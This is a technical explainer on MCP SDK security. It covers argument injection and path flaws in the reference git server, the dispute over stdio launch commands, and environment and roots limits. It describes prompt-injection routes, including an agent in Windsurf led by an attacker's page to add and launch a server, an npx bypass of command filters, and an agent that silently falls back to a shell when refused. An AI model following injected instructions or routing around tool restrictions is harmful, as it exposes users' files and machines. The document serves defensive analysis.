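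The pattern for `path` rules out a leading hyphen, a leading slash, spaces and `..`, but only because it starts with `^` and ends with `$`. Without these, a JSON Schema pattern accepts any string that contains a match, so `[a-z0-9]+\.md` would accept a value that starts with a hyphen. The length limit gives less protection. Snyk recommends one because unusually long inputs often indicate an attack, but a harmful option can be shorter than many legitimate file names.

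A schema can check that `release-2` has the form of a branch name, but it cannot check whether the branch exists. A fixed pattern also cannot compare a path with a directory that the user chooses when starting the server.

Free text is also difficult to restrict. A commit message can start with a hyphen if it is a bulleted list, so a pattern that forbids hyphens would reject valid messages. Database queries are harder still, because the value is itself a program. Snyk describes servers that enforce read-only access by checking that a query starts with `SELECT`, but in PostgreSQL such a query can still call functions that end other users' connections. Snyk recommends a database account with few permissions, or a tool that takes the name of a query from a fixed list. The fixed list suits a schema well because it replaces free text with an enumerated value.

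Overly strict checks can push an agent toward less restricted tools. CleverThis has a git server for coding agents that only accepts directories on an allowlist. According to a comment in its code, one directory had to be added because, without it, all of one agent's git calls fail and the agent "silently falls back to bash", a general-purpose shell with far fewer limits in that setup. This is one project's experience, but it suggests that authors should test what an agent does after a refusal.

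nanohub-mcp's *Security and input hardening*, part of the documentation for a Python library, advises authors not to count schemas as validation at all. That is too pessimistic for the high-level Python class, but right for the low-level one in version 2, which doesn't enforce them.

### The flaws in the reference git server

The MCP project's reference servers include a git server, `mcp-server-git`. In mid-2025 the security company Cyata reported three flaws in it that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* shows the code before the fixes.

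In CVE-2025-68145, the server did not enforce its limit on which repository it could use. A user could start the server with `--repository` and a path, but every tool also took a `repo_path` from the model, and the server never checked it against the user's path. The model could therefore name any repository on the machine that the server process could reach. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fix checks that the requested path is within the allowed one.

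An SDK default could not have made this comparison, because `--repository` was the server's own setting and the SDK had no information about it. A helper would have been useful, but version 2's `safe_join` doesn't quite fit because it rejects absolute paths, which are a normal way to name a repository. The server's author would have had to write a variant.

CVE-2025-68143 was in `git_init`, the tool that creates repositories. The tool accepted any location, so it could turn a directory of private files into a repository, and the server's other tools could then read those files into the model's context. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the maintainers removed the tool in release 2025.9.25 because they intended the server only for existing repositories. An SDK can't make that decision, because `git_init` was working as its author wrote it. Operating-system limits on the server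 process could have reduced the damage.

CVE-2025-68144 was an argument injection vulnerability. The tools `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed the model's text to git without checking it, so git could read a supposed branch name as an option and overwrite a file. The server called GitPython, a library that builds the list of arguments and starts git without a shell, so the author's function contained no visible process call.

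The corrected code, reproduced in Glama's *git_diff*, has two checks:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName(...)
repo.rev_parse(target)
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

It first rejects any value that starts with a hyphen, then confirms that the value names a real revision. According to a comment, the hyphen check is still needed because someone who can alter the repository's files could create a revision whose name looks like an option. The number of context lines was already attached to its option with an equals sign.

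The pattern `^[^-]` in the schema would have prevented this flaw, because version 1 of the Python SDK checked arguments against the schema even in the low-level class that the server used. The pattern would have rejected almost no legitimate values, since git doesn't let users create branches whose names start with a hyphen. However, the server's author would have had to add it, and applying it to every string by default would have broken `git_commit`. After the fix, the schema still described `target` only as a string, so only the function's code provides the protection.

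Cyata's claim that the flaws work on any configuration is true for reading and overwriting files. To run code, the attacker also needed a way to write to a repository's configuration, such as the reference filesystem server or a code editor's file-writing feature. Many users had one of these installed alongside the git server.

The maintainers were slow to accept the reports. They marked the first, sent on 24 June 2025, as informative a day later. Cyata reported the argument injection and the way to run code on 6 July. The maintainers reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The fix for the argument injection came on 17 December, more than five months after Cyata reported it. The Hacker News (2026) gives CVSS version 3 severity scores of 8.8 for the `git_init` flaw and 8.1 for the argument injection, but version 4 scores of 6.5 and 6.4. The seven-day deadline for serious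 vulnerabilities applies to top-tier SDKs, not to reference servers, and these flaws would have met its threshold of 7.0 only under version 3.

### Later problems in git servers

A fourth flaw in the reference server arose because its `git_add` tool used a GitPython function to edit git's list of staged files directly, instead of calling the git program. That function accepted paths outside the repository, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail*, so a later commit and push could have sent private files to a remote server. GitLab reports that the fix, in release 2026.1.14, passes the paths to the git program, which rejects any outside the repository. Passing values to another program can therefore add a check as well as a risk, as long as the program doesn't treat them as options.

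Model Context Protocol's *mcp-server-git* now runs on the high-level class in version 2 of the SDK. Its documentation lists the guards against injected options among the server's own errors. It also warns that, without `--repository`, the server can read and change any repository its process can reach. The ready-made configuration for Visual Studio Code on the same page omits `--repository`, so a user who copies it runs the server without that restriction.

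Other developers have made the same mistake since the fix. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes another git server whose `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show` tools didn't check for a leading hyphen. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) lists a severity of 8.7 and dates the record to 4 September 2026, almost nine months after the reference server's fix. This is probably the server with the quoted branch name from the 2025 command injection, since the package name is the same. The README of *Git MCP Server*, which seems to describe that project too, lists "no shell interpolation" as a feature. If it is the same project, its developers stopped passing commands through a shell but didn't check these arguments for leading hyphens.

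The labels on these tools can also mislead. MCP lets an author mark a tool as read-only, which helps the host decide whether to ask the user before a call. The reference server marks `git_diff` this way, and PolicyLayer's *git_diff*, a vendor's catalogue entry for the tool, rates it as a read operation with minimal risk even if an AI agent misuses it. Before the fix, however, the tool could overwrite files, and a host that skipped approval for read-only tools would have let the harmful call through. The Python SDK's documentation describes such labels as hints that provide no security.

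### Teaching examples that people install

On the front page of its reference server repository, the Model Context Protocol project describes the servers as educational examples and "not as production-ready solutions", and asks developers to add safeguards that suit their own situation. The project's *Security Policy* also excludes the repository from vulnerability reporting, although the maintainers eventually accepted Cyata's.

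The front page also makes the servers easy to use, with installation commands and configurations to paste into Claude Desktop. It describes the filesystem server as offering "secure file operations". Readers have understandably taken this as a recommendation. The NSA refers organizations to the same page to help them find projects with reliable integrations, which contradicts the page's own warning.

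Developers also copy code from the servers. Glama's *MCP Tool Development Guidelines (Python SDK)*, one project's instructions for its programmers, cites the reference git server's code as a pattern for handling calls. The guide copies the way the server routes calls, not its `git_diff` function. Techzine concludes that all implementations that closely followed the git server's example before 18 December 2025 are vulnerable. This is reasonable for any server that copied the unsafe lines, but Techzine doesn't identify one.

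Fixes can also spread through copying. Glama's *git-mcp-server*, a later project, rejects leading hyphens and checks that revisions exist, as the corrected reference server does. It also requires `confirmed=True` for 12 destructive tools. This requirement offers limited protection because the model sets `confirmed` itself and can do so while following injected instructions.

The warning gives fair notice to a company deciding whether to run one of these servers, but it is a poor excuse for unsafe code in an example. A developer who learns from the example has no particular reason to suspect the unsafe line, and fixing the original doesn't fix the copies. The PyPI page for *fsguard-mcp*, a competing package, reports five path confinement flaws across the reference filesystem and git servers in ten months. The package's author benefits from a high count, but the individual flaws are on public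 record.

### Why the SDK doesn't see the call

The author's function starts git through the language's own process library, such as `subprocess` in Python or `child_process` in Node.js, so the call never passes through the SDK. In the git server, the function called git through GitPython, so even the author's code didn't show the full command.

A Python SDK could observe more than this by registering an audit hook, a function that runs whenever the program starts a process through `subprocess` and can stop the process by raising an error. The hook could refuse a process if an item in its argument list began with a hyphen and was identical to a value from the current tool call. This check would have caught the flaw in `git_diff`. It would miss values that the author had altered or combined with other text, and it would interfere with tools that accept options on purpose. Some languages also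 have no such hook.

There is also a case for leaving command injection to the language, whose process libraries already let callers pass arguments as a list. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) classifies command injection as a conventional threat that MCP did not create. However, it treats over-reliance on the model as specific to MCP, with tool authors writing overly permissive tools because they assume the model will call them safely. An SDK is well placed to counter this because, unlike the process library, it can identify which values came from the model.

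### What an SDK could offer instead

A process helper could do for arguments what `safe_join` does for paths. The important feature would be to keep the author's words apart from the model's:

```python
def run_program(command, *values):
    for value in values:
        if value.startswith("-"):
            raise ValueError("value looks like an option")
    return subprocess.run([*command, *values],
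                          capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=30)

run_program(["git", "log", "--oneline", "--"], path)
```

The tool author writes `command`, including the right marker, and all input from the model goes into `values`. The helper never starts a shell of its own, and it rejects values that start with a hyphen even if the author forgets the marker. It would need a table of programs and subcommands to choose the marker itself. Some Windows programs also use a slash for options, and batch files would still need special treatment.

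The path safety module in the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK has three functions, none of which deals with program arguments. Some projects have their own partial solutions. Docs.rs' *symgraph 2026.6.14* documents a Rust server whose author wants every file read and every git working directory to go through a function also called `safe_join`. This limits where git runs but doesn't check the arguments it receives. The advice in nanohub-mcp is closer to a full solution: authors should give the model a random identifier for each stored run instead of a path, and look up the identifier through one helper before any call to `subprocess`. The manuals server could number its manuals in the same way, so that git would never receive text from the model.

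Restricted argument types would need less change to existing code. An SDK could ship definitions such as this one:

```python
GitRevision = Annotated[str, Field(pattern=r"^[^-]", max_length=200)]
```

An author would then declare `target: GitRevision` where the git server had `target: str`. The SDK would enforce the rule on every call, and the client would see it in the schema. The author would still have to choose the type, but a reviewer can spot a plain `str` in a function's signature much more easily than a missing check in its body. Authors already write such rules by hand. For example, the branch name validator in the git server listed on Glama rejects names that start with a hyphen, end in `.lock` or contain double slashes, among other things. A shared type would spare each author from working out these rules.

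Static analysis, which inspects source code without running it, could warn authors before release. Snyk, which sells a static analysis tool, recommends the technique for MCP servers. The `@mcp.tool()` line helps by marking which functions receive untrusted values. An analyser can then follow those values to a process call, though it needs extra rules to recognise a call made inside a library such as GitPython. An SDK's maintainers could publish those rules without changing how existing servers behave, whereas a new runtime check might break working tools.

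The NSA more strictly recommends that developers block or restrict the forwarding of parameters whenever their source is unclear or may be a user. Taken literally, this would rule out `manual_history` in its present form, since it exists to forward a value that the model chose. Replacing the path with a number from the server's own list would satisfy the recommendation, but the model would need an extra call to find the number.

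## The dispute over commands that start a local server

An application usually starts a local server through the SDK, whereas `manual_history` starts its git process without it. Under the stdio transport, the client's half of the SDK starts the server by running whatever command the application supplies. In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this is a flaw in MCP and that every application built on the SDKs inherits it. Anthropic and several other companies replied that the launch works as intended and that applications must control who chooses the command.

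### How the SDK starts a server

To add the manuals server to a desktop host, a user puts an entry like this in the host's configuration file:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "manuals": {"command": "python",
              "args": ["/srv/docs/manuals_server.py"]}}}
```

The host passes the command and arguments to its SDK. The SDK starts `python` as a new process, connects to its standard input and output, and sends it a first MCP message. If the process returns a valid reply, the host can request the list of tools. Otherwise, the SDK reports an error.

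The program has already run by the time the error appears. If the entry contained `touch`, a command that creates an empty file, the SDK would report a failed connection, but `touch` would already have created the file. A command that deletes files would also delete them before the error appeared.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* criticises running the command before checking the reply as "Execute first, validate second". But running a program is the only general way to find out whether it is an MCP server. A valid reply doesn't show that the program is safe, because a malicious program can copy the user's files and then answer correctly. A stricter test of the reply would stop only attackers whose programs don't imitate a server.

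The field is meant to hold a command, and the Python SDK starts the program directly, without a shell. A harmful command is therefore a valid value, and escaping special characters would not stop this attack. Unlike the injections in git tools, it needs no semicolon or leading hyphen.

### Who sets the command

OX illustrates the danger by contrasting two uses of the Python SDK's `StdioServerParameters` class. Adapted to the manuals server, they look like this:

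```python
# The developer chose the program
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["manuals_server.py"])

# Whoever filled in the form chooses the program
StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

In both cases, the SDK receives ordinary strings with nothing to show where they came from. The security company Penligent says the risk lies in products that let a user, a web request, a model or a marketplace determine which program to start.

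| Who sets the command | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The developer, in the source code | Nothing without changing the program |
| A user, in a file on their own computer | Nothing without changing the file or deceiving the user |
| Anyone who can reach a web form | Run commands on the operator's server |
| The author of a shared configuration or catalogue entry | Run commands on the computer of each user who accepts it |
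| An agent that can edit the configuration | Run commands on the user's computer through prompt injection |

A field for entering the command that starts a local server gives desktop users no new power, since they could run the same command in a terminal. But if a web service offers that field, any visitor can use it to run commands on the machine that hosts the service.

### What OX Security found

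The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Users could configure their own stdio server, and the researchers found that any operating system command entered there would run. They first suspected the adapter library from LangChain, a framework for building agents, but it passes the command on unchanged, so they traced the behaviour to the MCP SDK.

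According to flyingpenguin, OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026) on 15 April. Between those dates, it sent more than 30 reports to individual projects. OX directed its demands at Anthropic, although the company had already given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the affected products into four families:

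| How the attacker sets the command | Products |
|---|---|
| Through a form or settings that accept a command | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), LangFlow (no CVE) |
| By getting around a filter on commands | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
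| Through an agent that edits the configuration file | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| Through a web request that selects stdio when the interface doesn't offer it | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Letta (no CVE) |

OX's publications don't fully agree. OX Security's main post, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, lists malicious marketplace entries as the fourth family and gives Jaaz the same CVE number as Bisheng. The Hacker News (2026) repeats the duplicate number and combines the two versions of the fourth family into one attack.

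Requiring a login gave some of the products little protection. Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, lets anyone register. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agent workflows, gives a session token to any visitor, who can then submit a command. OX Security found 915 LangFlow installations through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, so the operators who put it online share the blame. But local use wasn't necessarily safe either, since a malicious web page could trigger a command on the computer of a visitor who was running GPT Researcher.

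Prompt injection could set the launch command in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read a page that the attacker controlled and added a server to the configuration file without showing the change. The editor then started that server without the user clicking anything. OX's report page lists the editor Cursor as open to the same zero-click attack, but the main post says only Windsurf was. The advisory supports the main post, because it says every other editor and coding assistant required at least one user action.

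OX also ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, only some of which it has named. One was Letta, a service for building agents with long-term memory. Its web interface offered only network connections to MCP servers, but its code also accepted stdio. The researchers intercepted the request that tests a new connection, changed the connection type to stdio and added a command, which ran on Letta's production servers. DocsGPT, a platform for building agents that answer questions from documents, had the same flaw on its production servers.

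These tests are the strongest part of the disclosure because they show that companies running commercial services had missed the danger. They are weaker evidence of how much damage an attacker could have done. Some vendors told OX Security that they run such commands in a container. OX Security agrees that this can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

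In a separate test, OX submitted a harmless demonstration server to 11 catalogues of MCP servers, and nine published it without a security review. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond. The test provides useful evidence about the catalogues but little about the SDK, because installing an MCP server means running someone else's program, and a malicious one can do harm even if an ordinary command starts it.

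Other researchers had already found similar flaws. OX lists five earlier CVEs from 2025 and 2026, in products including Cursor, the chat application LibreChat and the MCP project's own testing tool, MCP Inspector.

### What the exposure figures count

OX's headline figures are 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Neither counts systems on which an attacker could run a command.

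The figure of 150 million downloads appears to be the sum for three packages. flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for the MCP Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a gateway that connects applications to many language models) and 22 million for FastMCP, for a total of 152 million. But OX Security attributes the 150 million to the MCP SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. The page for OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* has 150 million in its title and 50 million in its key findings.

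The sum counts some installations more than once, because installing FastMCP normally also downloads the MCP SDK it depends on. Automated build systems also download the same package repeatedly. More importantly, many of the downloaded copies never run the launch code. A developer who installs the Python SDK to write the manuals server gets `StdioServerParameters` with it, but that server never starts another one.

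The 200,000 figure is an estimate. According to flyingpenguin, OX identified 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan and estimated the rest. OX's posts do not explain how it got from 7,374 to 200,000. A Shodan result can show that a product is reachable from the internet, but a command sent to it may still fail because of a login requirement, a newer version or a setting.

Later accounts made the estimate sound firmer. The main post gives only an upper limit, "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, OX Security's summary for managers, has "200K+ exposed servers", and bdtechtalks wrote of more than 200,000 public servers.

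CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) quotes a further claim in OX's report that the exploit let the researchers take over thousands of public servers. The cases OX describes in detail don't include a takeover on that scale, so the claim probably refers to what an attacker could do. The list of affected products is better evidence than any of these totals, because maintainers and other researchers can check each entry.

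### What Anthropic replied

Anthropic's position is known mainly through OX. According to flyingpenguin, OX's report quotes the company as calling the launch "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a "secure default". In a second statement to OX, printed by ITPro, Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Tom's Hardware and other outlets repeated the word "expected", which also comes from OX's account of the exchange. ITPro asked Anthropic for comment but printed no reply.

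The two statements concern different complaints. The first is reasonable if it is about who can connect to a server. A stdio server needs no network port, and the Model Context Protocol's guide to security best practices recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to just the client. But using stdio doesn't determine who may choose the command that starts the server. The second statement fits a code editor, where an agent proposes a change to a configuration file and the user can refuse it. It doesn't fit LangFlow or Letta, where the attacker submits the command directly and no other user has to approve it.

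Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain made the application's author responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP replied that stdio starts a subprocess by design. Cursor pointed out that a user must accept the edit. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival product, argues that these similar answers suggest nobody had thought hard about the threat. A simpler explanation is that all of these products exist partly to start programs their users choose. Google instead called the behaviour in its coding agent Gemini CLI a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

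### What the project's own rules require

According to the MCP project's security policy for the specification and SDKs, a stdio client and server may run with the same privileges, and the SDK protects neither from the other. A malicious server can already run any code once someone has started it. The policy states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", so anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce that limit by other means.

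This reasoning is sound for a program that the user meant to run. But it assumes the server is already running, whereas OX's complaint is about how an attacker gets to choose the program. The policy treats injection flaws in the official SDKs as vulnerabilities, so the dispute depends partly on whether passing on a command counts as an injection flaw. The full policy, `SECURITY.md` in the specification's repository, also contains the project's trust model and a list of behaviours the project considers intentional.

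After OX's report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with MCP adapters, especially stdio ones, according to ITPro. flyingpenguin points out that the update changed the documentation and not the code.

The best practices guide has firmer rules for clients that can set up a local server with one click. Before running the command, such a client must show it in full, including its arguments, identify it as potentially dangerous, and get the user's explicit approval. The guide recommends running the server in a sandbox but does not require it.

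These rules don't cover a web service whose visitors enter the command themselves. The nearest guidance is for proxies, programs that start servers on a client's behalf. The guide describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns that using it in a proxy can let someone who attacks a web page take control of the whole machine. It recommends that proxies isolate the programs they start and require extra authorization for dangerous commands.

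### Where the fault lies

Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited the MCP server of the compliance tool CISO Assistant after the disclosure, blames the applications. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite explains that the SDK relies on the host application to check the launch settings, and that the vulnerable hosts let untrusted input reach those settings. CISO Assistant's server starts no other servers, so it has no field where an attacker could enter launch settings. Smimite adds that the official Python SDK is absent from OX's list of affected products. This point is fair for the part of the SDK that developers use to write servers, but the same package contains the client code that OX criticises.

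OX accepts that developers could prevent the attack but doubts that enough of them will. Its researchers told ITPro that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the problem. OX sells a product that detects the pattern, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* takes a middle position, arguing that developers are responsible for what they build but that the number of successful attacks shows many are failing.

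Smimite is right about the immediate cause. The SDK can't detect that a string came from a web form, and banning it from starting programs would make stdio useless. But the same mistake in more than a dozen products suggests that the SDK gives developers too little warning. `command` looks like any other setting, and an application that passes untrusted input to it works normally in testing.

### How well the proposed remedies would work

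OX proposed several changes to the SDK, while the MCP project relies on consent in the host. Their likely effects differ between the three main kinds of attack:

| Remedy | A form accepts a command | A request selects hidden stdio | An agent edits the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted program names | Weak, because permitted programs can run other commands | Weak for the same reason | Weak for the same reason |
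| Complete commands defined in advance | Stops the attack | Stops the attack | Works only if the agent can't change the definitions |
| An explicit unsafe flag | Warns the developer | Stops the attack if the service leaves the flag off | No effect, because the editor needs the flag on |
| Consent before launch | No effect, because the attacker can consent | No effect, because the attacker can consent | Works if the user understands the command |

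CSO Online reports that OX wanted a default "allowlist" that blocks `sh`, `bash`, `powershell`, `curl`, `rm` and other risky programs. This is a blocklist, since it permits any program not on it. An attacker could use `python` or `node` to do much the same things.

A true allowlist would have to include `python`, `node` and `npx`, because developers start many MCP servers with them. Flowise, another tool for building agent workflows, had such a list and also removed special characters. OX bypassed both protections in one step using `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages but also has an option to run a command supplied as text. Flowise permitted `npx` by name, so OX put the harmful command in its arguments. OX used the same bypass on Upsonic, a framework for building agents.

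Blocking that one option would not be enough, because `npx` is normally used to run code that someone else has published. OX Security concludes that filtering cannot work while the architecture allows any process to start. That is a fair criticism of asking each developer to write a filter, but it also applies to OX's own proposal, because a list of program names would be just as easy to bypass if it were built into the SDK.

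One third-party library, llmist, already has a list of this kind. According to its *MCP Security*, it accepts only listed commands unless the developer adds `trust: true`, and it rejects spaces and shell characters in the command field. The rule against those characters would not have stopped the Flowise bypass by itself, because the attacker can put the text in the arguments field. llmist's documentation describes the list as necessary but not sufficient.

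OX's other version of the list is much stronger. The developer defines complete commands in advance, including their arguments, and the user chooses one by name:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "manuals": StdioServerParameters(
        command="python", args=["/srv/docs/manuals_server.py"]),
}
params = SERVERS[form["server"]]
```

A visitor can now send only a name, and an unknown name raises an error before any program starts. The SDK already allows this, so a hosted service can adopt it without waiting for the maintainers. It suits a desktop host less well, because users want to add servers that the host's developer doesn't know about. The list then has to be a file that users can edit. Windsurf had such a file, and the attack succeeded because the agent could edit it too.

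The flag OX suggested would look like this:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"],
                      allow_unsafe_command_execution=True)
```

The command in OX's example is fixed and harmless, which shows why it is hard to decide when to require the flag. If every launch needs it, developers will copy it from the first tutorial they read, and it will no longer single out the dangerous cases. Requiring it only for commands from outside the program doesn't solve the problem, because the SDK receives those commands and fixed ones as the same kind of string and would have to tell them apart.

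Python's `LiteralString` type offers a partial solution. A type checker warns when a parameter declared with this type receives a value that did not come from text in the program's own source. An SDK could use the type for the normal launch function and provide a second, plainly named function for commands from elsewhere. Only developers who run a type checker would see the warning, and desktop hosts would always need the second function.

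A flag that keeps stdio off until the application turns it on would be most useful where a developer doesn't intend to use stdio. LangChain's adapter takes a dictionary of settings in which `"transport": "stdio"` is an ordinary value, alongside the command to run. A developer who expects web addresses and passes on a user's settings unchanged has enabled local commands without writing any code for them. With the flag off, a user's attempt to start a local command would fail.

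The flag would have to be separate from those settings, because an attacker who can write `"command"` can also write `"trust": true`. Some other frameworks already require explicit flags for dangerous features. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX told bdtechtalks that the flag's name should make clear that the function runs arbitrary commands and should not receive user input. A distinctive name would also help reviewers find the risky calls.

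Consent works best in code editors, where the user giving it is the one at risk. But approving an edit to a file protects the user less than approving the command in it. OX found that some products ask for approval when the user doesn't know what the new configuration contains, which falls short of the MCP project's rule for one-click setup. Even a full command may not tell the user much, since `npx` followed by a package name doesn't show what the package will do.

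The advantage of fixing each product separately is that its developers know whether they need stdio. A hosted service that only connects to remote servers can remove the option and close this route completely. But someone has to find and report the flaw in every product. OX told LangFlow's maintainers on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March, more than nine weeks later.

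In April, The Hacker News marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched. Upsonic's developers added a warning to version 0.72.0. Letta and DocsGPT had fixed their own websites, but OX still listed their open-source releases as affected, so people who ran their own copies remained exposed.

LiteLLM's maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.83.6-nightly and 1.83.7-stable. As with Flowise, an allowlist in LiteLLM that permits `npx` or `python` must be combined with limits on their arguments or on who may add a server. The original attack required a login, so limiting who may add a server matters as much as the allowlist.

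### Whether the SDKs have changed

No official SDK appears to have adopted OX's list or flag since the disclosure. In April 2026 The Hacker News reported that the behaviour remained in the reference implementation. Cantina, a security company, says the official SDKs take a command and its arguments and start the process on the user's machine.

The MCP project's Security Interest Group, which discusses threats to the protocol, lists the isolation of stdio processes as a topic it shares with the transports working group. Isolation would limit what a program can access after it starts, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from choosing which program to run.

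## Limiting what a started server can reach

Limits on a server's process still work when the server's own checks are missing or wrong. If the process can't open `/srv/secret.txt`, `read_manual` can't return it, whatever path the model sends. But a server that a client starts over stdio normally runs with the user's privileges. The manuals server needs only one directory, Python and git, yet it can also open the user's documents, browser data and private keys, and connect to any address that the user can.

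The Python SDK's launch class, `StdioServerParameters`, has six settings: the command, its arguments, extra environment variables, the working directory and two for text encoding. None of them restricts the server's access to files or the network, and the working directory only determines where relative paths start. The SDKs offer some control over environment variables, but their defaults differ.

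### Which environment variables a server inherits

Environment variables are named pieces of text that a new process normally copies from the program that started it. Many developers keep API keys in them. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the Python client builds a new server's environment from a shorter list:

```python
get_default_environment() | (server.env or {})
```

The function on the left copies only the variables on a fixed list, and the part on the right adds any that the developer specified. On Linux and macOS, the list is `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`. The Windows list is longer and includes system variables such as `SYSTEMROOT`. The function also skips any variable whose value begins with `()`, because the bash shell stores functions in that form and old versions of bash could run commands hidden after a function definition.

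The TypeScript client uses an equivalent function when the developer doesn't specify an environment, according to Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*. An older copy of its code in Glama's *Codebase MCP* has the same six names for Linux and macOS, with a comment that `sudo`'s defaults inspired the list. `sudo` is a Unix program that runs a command as another user, usually the administrator. It filters variables to protect a powerful program from the person who starts it, but an MCP client has the opposite aim of protecting the user from the program.

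If a server needs a key, the client has to pass it explicitly. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Client transports* sets `env={"BOOKSHOP_API_KEY": "secret"}`, which gives the server that key but no others from the user's environment.

The C# SDK has the opposite default. A new server inherits every environment variable unless the developer sets `InheritEnvironmentVariables` to false, according to Model Context Protocol's *Transports*. The same page warns that this can expose `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `OPENAI_API_KEY` to third-party servers. The SDK includes a function that returns roughly the same short list as the other two SDKs, but the developer has to call it. The project's sample clients turn inheritance off, but the first example on the documentation page leaves it on, so a developer who copies that example gives the server any keys stored in those variables.

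### What a shorter environment protects

Suppose a user sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal and starts the host from there. If an attacker makes the manuals server print its environment, the output includes the token when a C# client with default settings started the server, but not when a Python client did.

Passing a server fewer environment variables does not protect credentials stored in files. Git, cloud tools and SSH often keep credentials in the home directory, which the server can read whether or not it receives `HOME`. Model Context Protocol's guide to security best practices gives an example of a malicious startup command that installs a package and then sends the user's private SSH key to a website.

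On Linux, the server can often recover the withheld variables too. Each process's starting environment is in the file `/proc/<number>/environ`, which other processes belonging to the same user can usually read. An attacker could use `read_manual` to get the host's process number from `/proc/self/status` and then read the host's variables. The short list therefore protects better against accidental leaks, such as a server writing its environment to a log, than against a deliberate search.

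Even this mild restriction has broken working setups. *Add PATHEXT to default STDIO env vars in windows* (timesler, 2025) added a variable that Windows needs to find many executable files, and the Python SDK's maintainers merged it that August. fbricon (2025) reported that the coding assistant Continue couldn't find `npx` on a machine where a version manager had installed Node.js, because Continue passed on little more than `PATH`. fbricon proposed passing every variable, but also suggested that `HOME` and perhaps a couple of others would be enough. The smaller fix would have kept API keys away from the servers. When a default leaves out a few variables that servers need, developers may remove the restriction altogether instead of adding those variables.

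Some hosts and libraries have kept the short list anyway. OpenAI's coding agent Codex adopted one in *update McpClient::new_stdio_client() to accept an env*, a code change based on Anthropic's Claude Code. On Windows, Codex's servers then often failed to start unless users supplied variables for each server, so its developers expanded the list in *rmcp client*. LangChain's MCP adapters also use the SDK's default subset when the developer specifies no environment.

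### Why roots do not confine a server

Roots, the client's list of directories for a server to work in, don't restrict the process either. Under the July 2026 revision, the exchange starts when the client calls a tool. The server replies that it needs more information and includes a `roots/list` request. The client then repeats the call with the list attached:

```json
{"roots": [{"uri": "file:///srv/docs/manuals",
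            "name": "Manuals"}]}
```

A server can request a list of directories, called roots, from the client, but the server's code opens files without going through the client. Roots would have no effect on `read_manual`, which never requests the list. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), the specification's page on the feature, recommends that servers respect the listed directories and check paths against them, but the protocol does not enforce this.

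The name "roots" and some of the documentation suggest stronger protection than roots provide. Model Context Protocol's *Roots*, the Ruby SDK's guide, states that roots "define the boundaries of where a server can operate". A developer who takes this literally may leave out the containment check needed to enforce those boundaries.

In April 2026, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed retiring roots. Few clients supported roots and few servers relied on them. Servers could ignore the list, which limited its value, and developers could supply directories in more explicit ways. Van Gent also argued that removing roots would improve security, because a malicious server could use the list to plan path traversal. That benefit is small for a local server, which can usually explore the user's directories without the list. The risk of mistaking roots for a boundary is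 a better security reason to retire them.

The July 2026 revision deprecated roots but did not remove them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), they can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and the core maintainers may decide to wait longer.

Some existing code has stopped working with newer clients. In version 2 of the Python SDK, the old `list_roots()` call produces a warning on any connection. On a connection that uses the July 2026 revision, the call also fails because the server can no longer send requests to the client, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*. This failure could weaken a server that uses roots as a limit. If the server skips its check when the list of roots is empty, as the 2025 Go prototype did, it would also skip the check after a failed request that it treated as an empty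 list.

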